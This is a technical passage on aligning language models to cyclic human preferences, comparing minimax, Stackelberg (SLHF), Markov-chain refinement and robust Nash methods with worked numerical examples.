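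Randomizing might seem to be a way out. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes cycles as shifting the question from which response should win to which randomized target to choose. That suits a developer who is setting a policy for many conversations, since no other policy would beat the minimax policy more than half the time. But each person receives one response. Once the minimax policy has picked it, the share of judges who would have preferred its strongest rival is, on average,

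1/3 × 60% + 1/6 × 80% + 1/2 × 70% = 68.3%.

Always answering A keeps this figure at 60%. It also does better than the minimax policy if we count how many judges get their favourite or their last choice. In the mix of judges described at the start, 40% rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, 30% rank them C, A, B, and 10% have cyclic preferences. Always answering A gives 40% of judges their favourite and 20% their last choice, while the minimax policy gives about 32% their favourite and 32% their last choice.

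Randomizing does spread the least-liked responses more evenly among judges. Judges who rank the responses B, C, A always get their last choice from a model that answers A, but only a third of the time from the minimax policy. This benefits a group whose members ask many questions, but it does little for someone who asks once and receives the response they like least.

Offering several responses addresses the problem more directly. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) considers a user who picks a favourite from k responses by one policy and compares it with the best of ℓ responses by an opponent. If every judge has a consistent ranking, some policy wins or ties at least k/(k + ℓ) of the time, whatever policy the opponent uses. This guarantees 67% with two responses against one, and 80% with four against one. The formula makes sense because, if both sides used the same policy, each of the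 k + ℓ responses would be equally likely to be the favourite.

### A second response written after the first

People often ask a model to try again, and the second answer can then take account of the first. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, build their training method (SLHF) around this situation. A Leader policy π writes a response y, and a Follower policy ω sees y before writing its own response, y′. Without KL penalties, the two policies solve

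maximum over π of [minimum over ω of the average of P(y ≻ y′)].

In most Stackelberg games, the follower knows only the leader's policy. Here the Follower sees the Leader's actual response, so the Leader gains nothing by randomizing. In the running example, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B.

The Follower can always improve on the Leader's response because each of the three responses loses to another. If there were a Condorcet winner, the Leader would give it and the Follower could do no better than repeat it. Here the Leader does best by always choosing A, which limits the Follower to a 60% win rate. A Leader that used the minimax policy would lose 68.3% of the time, because the Follower would answer each response with one that most judges prefer. Retrying therefore favours the least exploitable single response as the first answer and a best response to it as the second.

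Pásztor and colleagues argue that this also helps individual users. Suppose the population is split equally among the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, and a user whose favourite is A keeps asking for new responses. Two independent draws from the minimax policy include A 56% of the time, while a random first response followed by the Follower's reply includes it 67% of the time. With three responses, the figures are 70% and 100%.

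However, showing the three responses in random order without repeats would give the same 67% and 100%. The example shows the value of not repeating a response, but not of following the majority's preferences. Following those preferences can even give users their last choice, as when someone who ranks A first, B second and C last asks for something better than A and gets C. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet learn from the user during the conversation.

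In tests of SLHF on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the Leader was about level with a policy trained by Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of the time. The Follower beat its own Leader 60.5% of the time. Training was important, because the original model produced a better response only 36% of the time when asked to improve the Leader's.

These results can be explained without a cycle. The Leader beat the original model 73.4% of the time, and the Follower beat it 80.0% of the time. If each policy has a single Bradley-Terry score, these rates imply that the Follower beats the Leader 59.2% of the time, which is close to the observed figure. The Follower may just write better responses, according to the preference model used to train and judge both policies.

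In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the second response, from the Follower, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 35.0% to 44.6%. But accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 71.7% to 61.9%. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may partly explain the drop, since the model also lost accuracy in the Follower's role before this training.

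### Refinement as a Markov chain

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, treat refinement as a process that can go on indefinitely. They consider the minimax objective pessimistic and question whether it suits the fine-tuning of generative models. In their method, each new response depends only on the one before, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. One version moves from response x to response y with probability proportional to

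π_ref(y) · exp([P(y ≻ x) − 1/2] / τ).

With equal reference shares and τ = 0.1, the chain in the running example moves from A to C 72% of the time, from C to B 84% and from B to A 95%. In the long run, it gives A 39% of the time, B 29% and C 32%. This mixture has an exploitability of 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the NLHF equilibrium with the same penalty. As τ approaches zero, the chain cycles through the three responses and spends a third of its time on each, regardless of the margins.

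Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain and NLHF give nearly the same result when preferences nearly fit a single score per response. Cycles also weaken their guarantee of how fast the chain settles. In the example, the distance from the long-run mixture is guaranteed to shrink by at least 80% per step at τ = 1, but only by about 2% at τ = 0.1.

The long-run mixture matters less if users stop when they are satisfied. Koriyama and Liang show that, in the equally split population, following the strongest preference at each step reduces the expected number of responses until a user sees their favourite from three to two. Again, a random order without repeats would do equally well. Their work is theoretical, and they leave implementation in language models to future research.

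### Whether to trust the preference model

A Follower that picks the response with the highest estimated win rate tends to pick responses that the preference model overrates. Suppose the model estimates B's win rate against A at 65%, when the true figure is 20%. The Follower will then replace A with B instead of C, and 80% of judges will prefer A.

Formenti and colleagues' search for such errors is also a game between a Leader and a Follower. The Follower writes responses that make five preference models disagree, while the Leader tries to write responses that keep the disagreement small. On pairs not used in training, the five models' average prediction contradicted a simulated judge 24.3% of the time. Among the 10% of pairs on which the models disagreed most, the rate was 40.6%.

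The trained policies found errors with high disagreement in 9.6% of pairs, up from 4.4% before training. But reversals of any kind fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so the training made errors easier to detect without making them more common. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting these errors produces a better preference model.

Another approach is to include the uncertainty in the game. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) looks for a policy with a high worst-case win rate over both the opponent's choices and a range of possible preferences. In the running example, suppose each win rate between two different responses could be off by up to five percentage points. The original minimax policy then guarantees a win rate of only 45.8%. The robust policy gives A, B and C about 36%, 16% and 48% of the time and guarantees 46.9%, if the true preferences lie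 within the assumed range.
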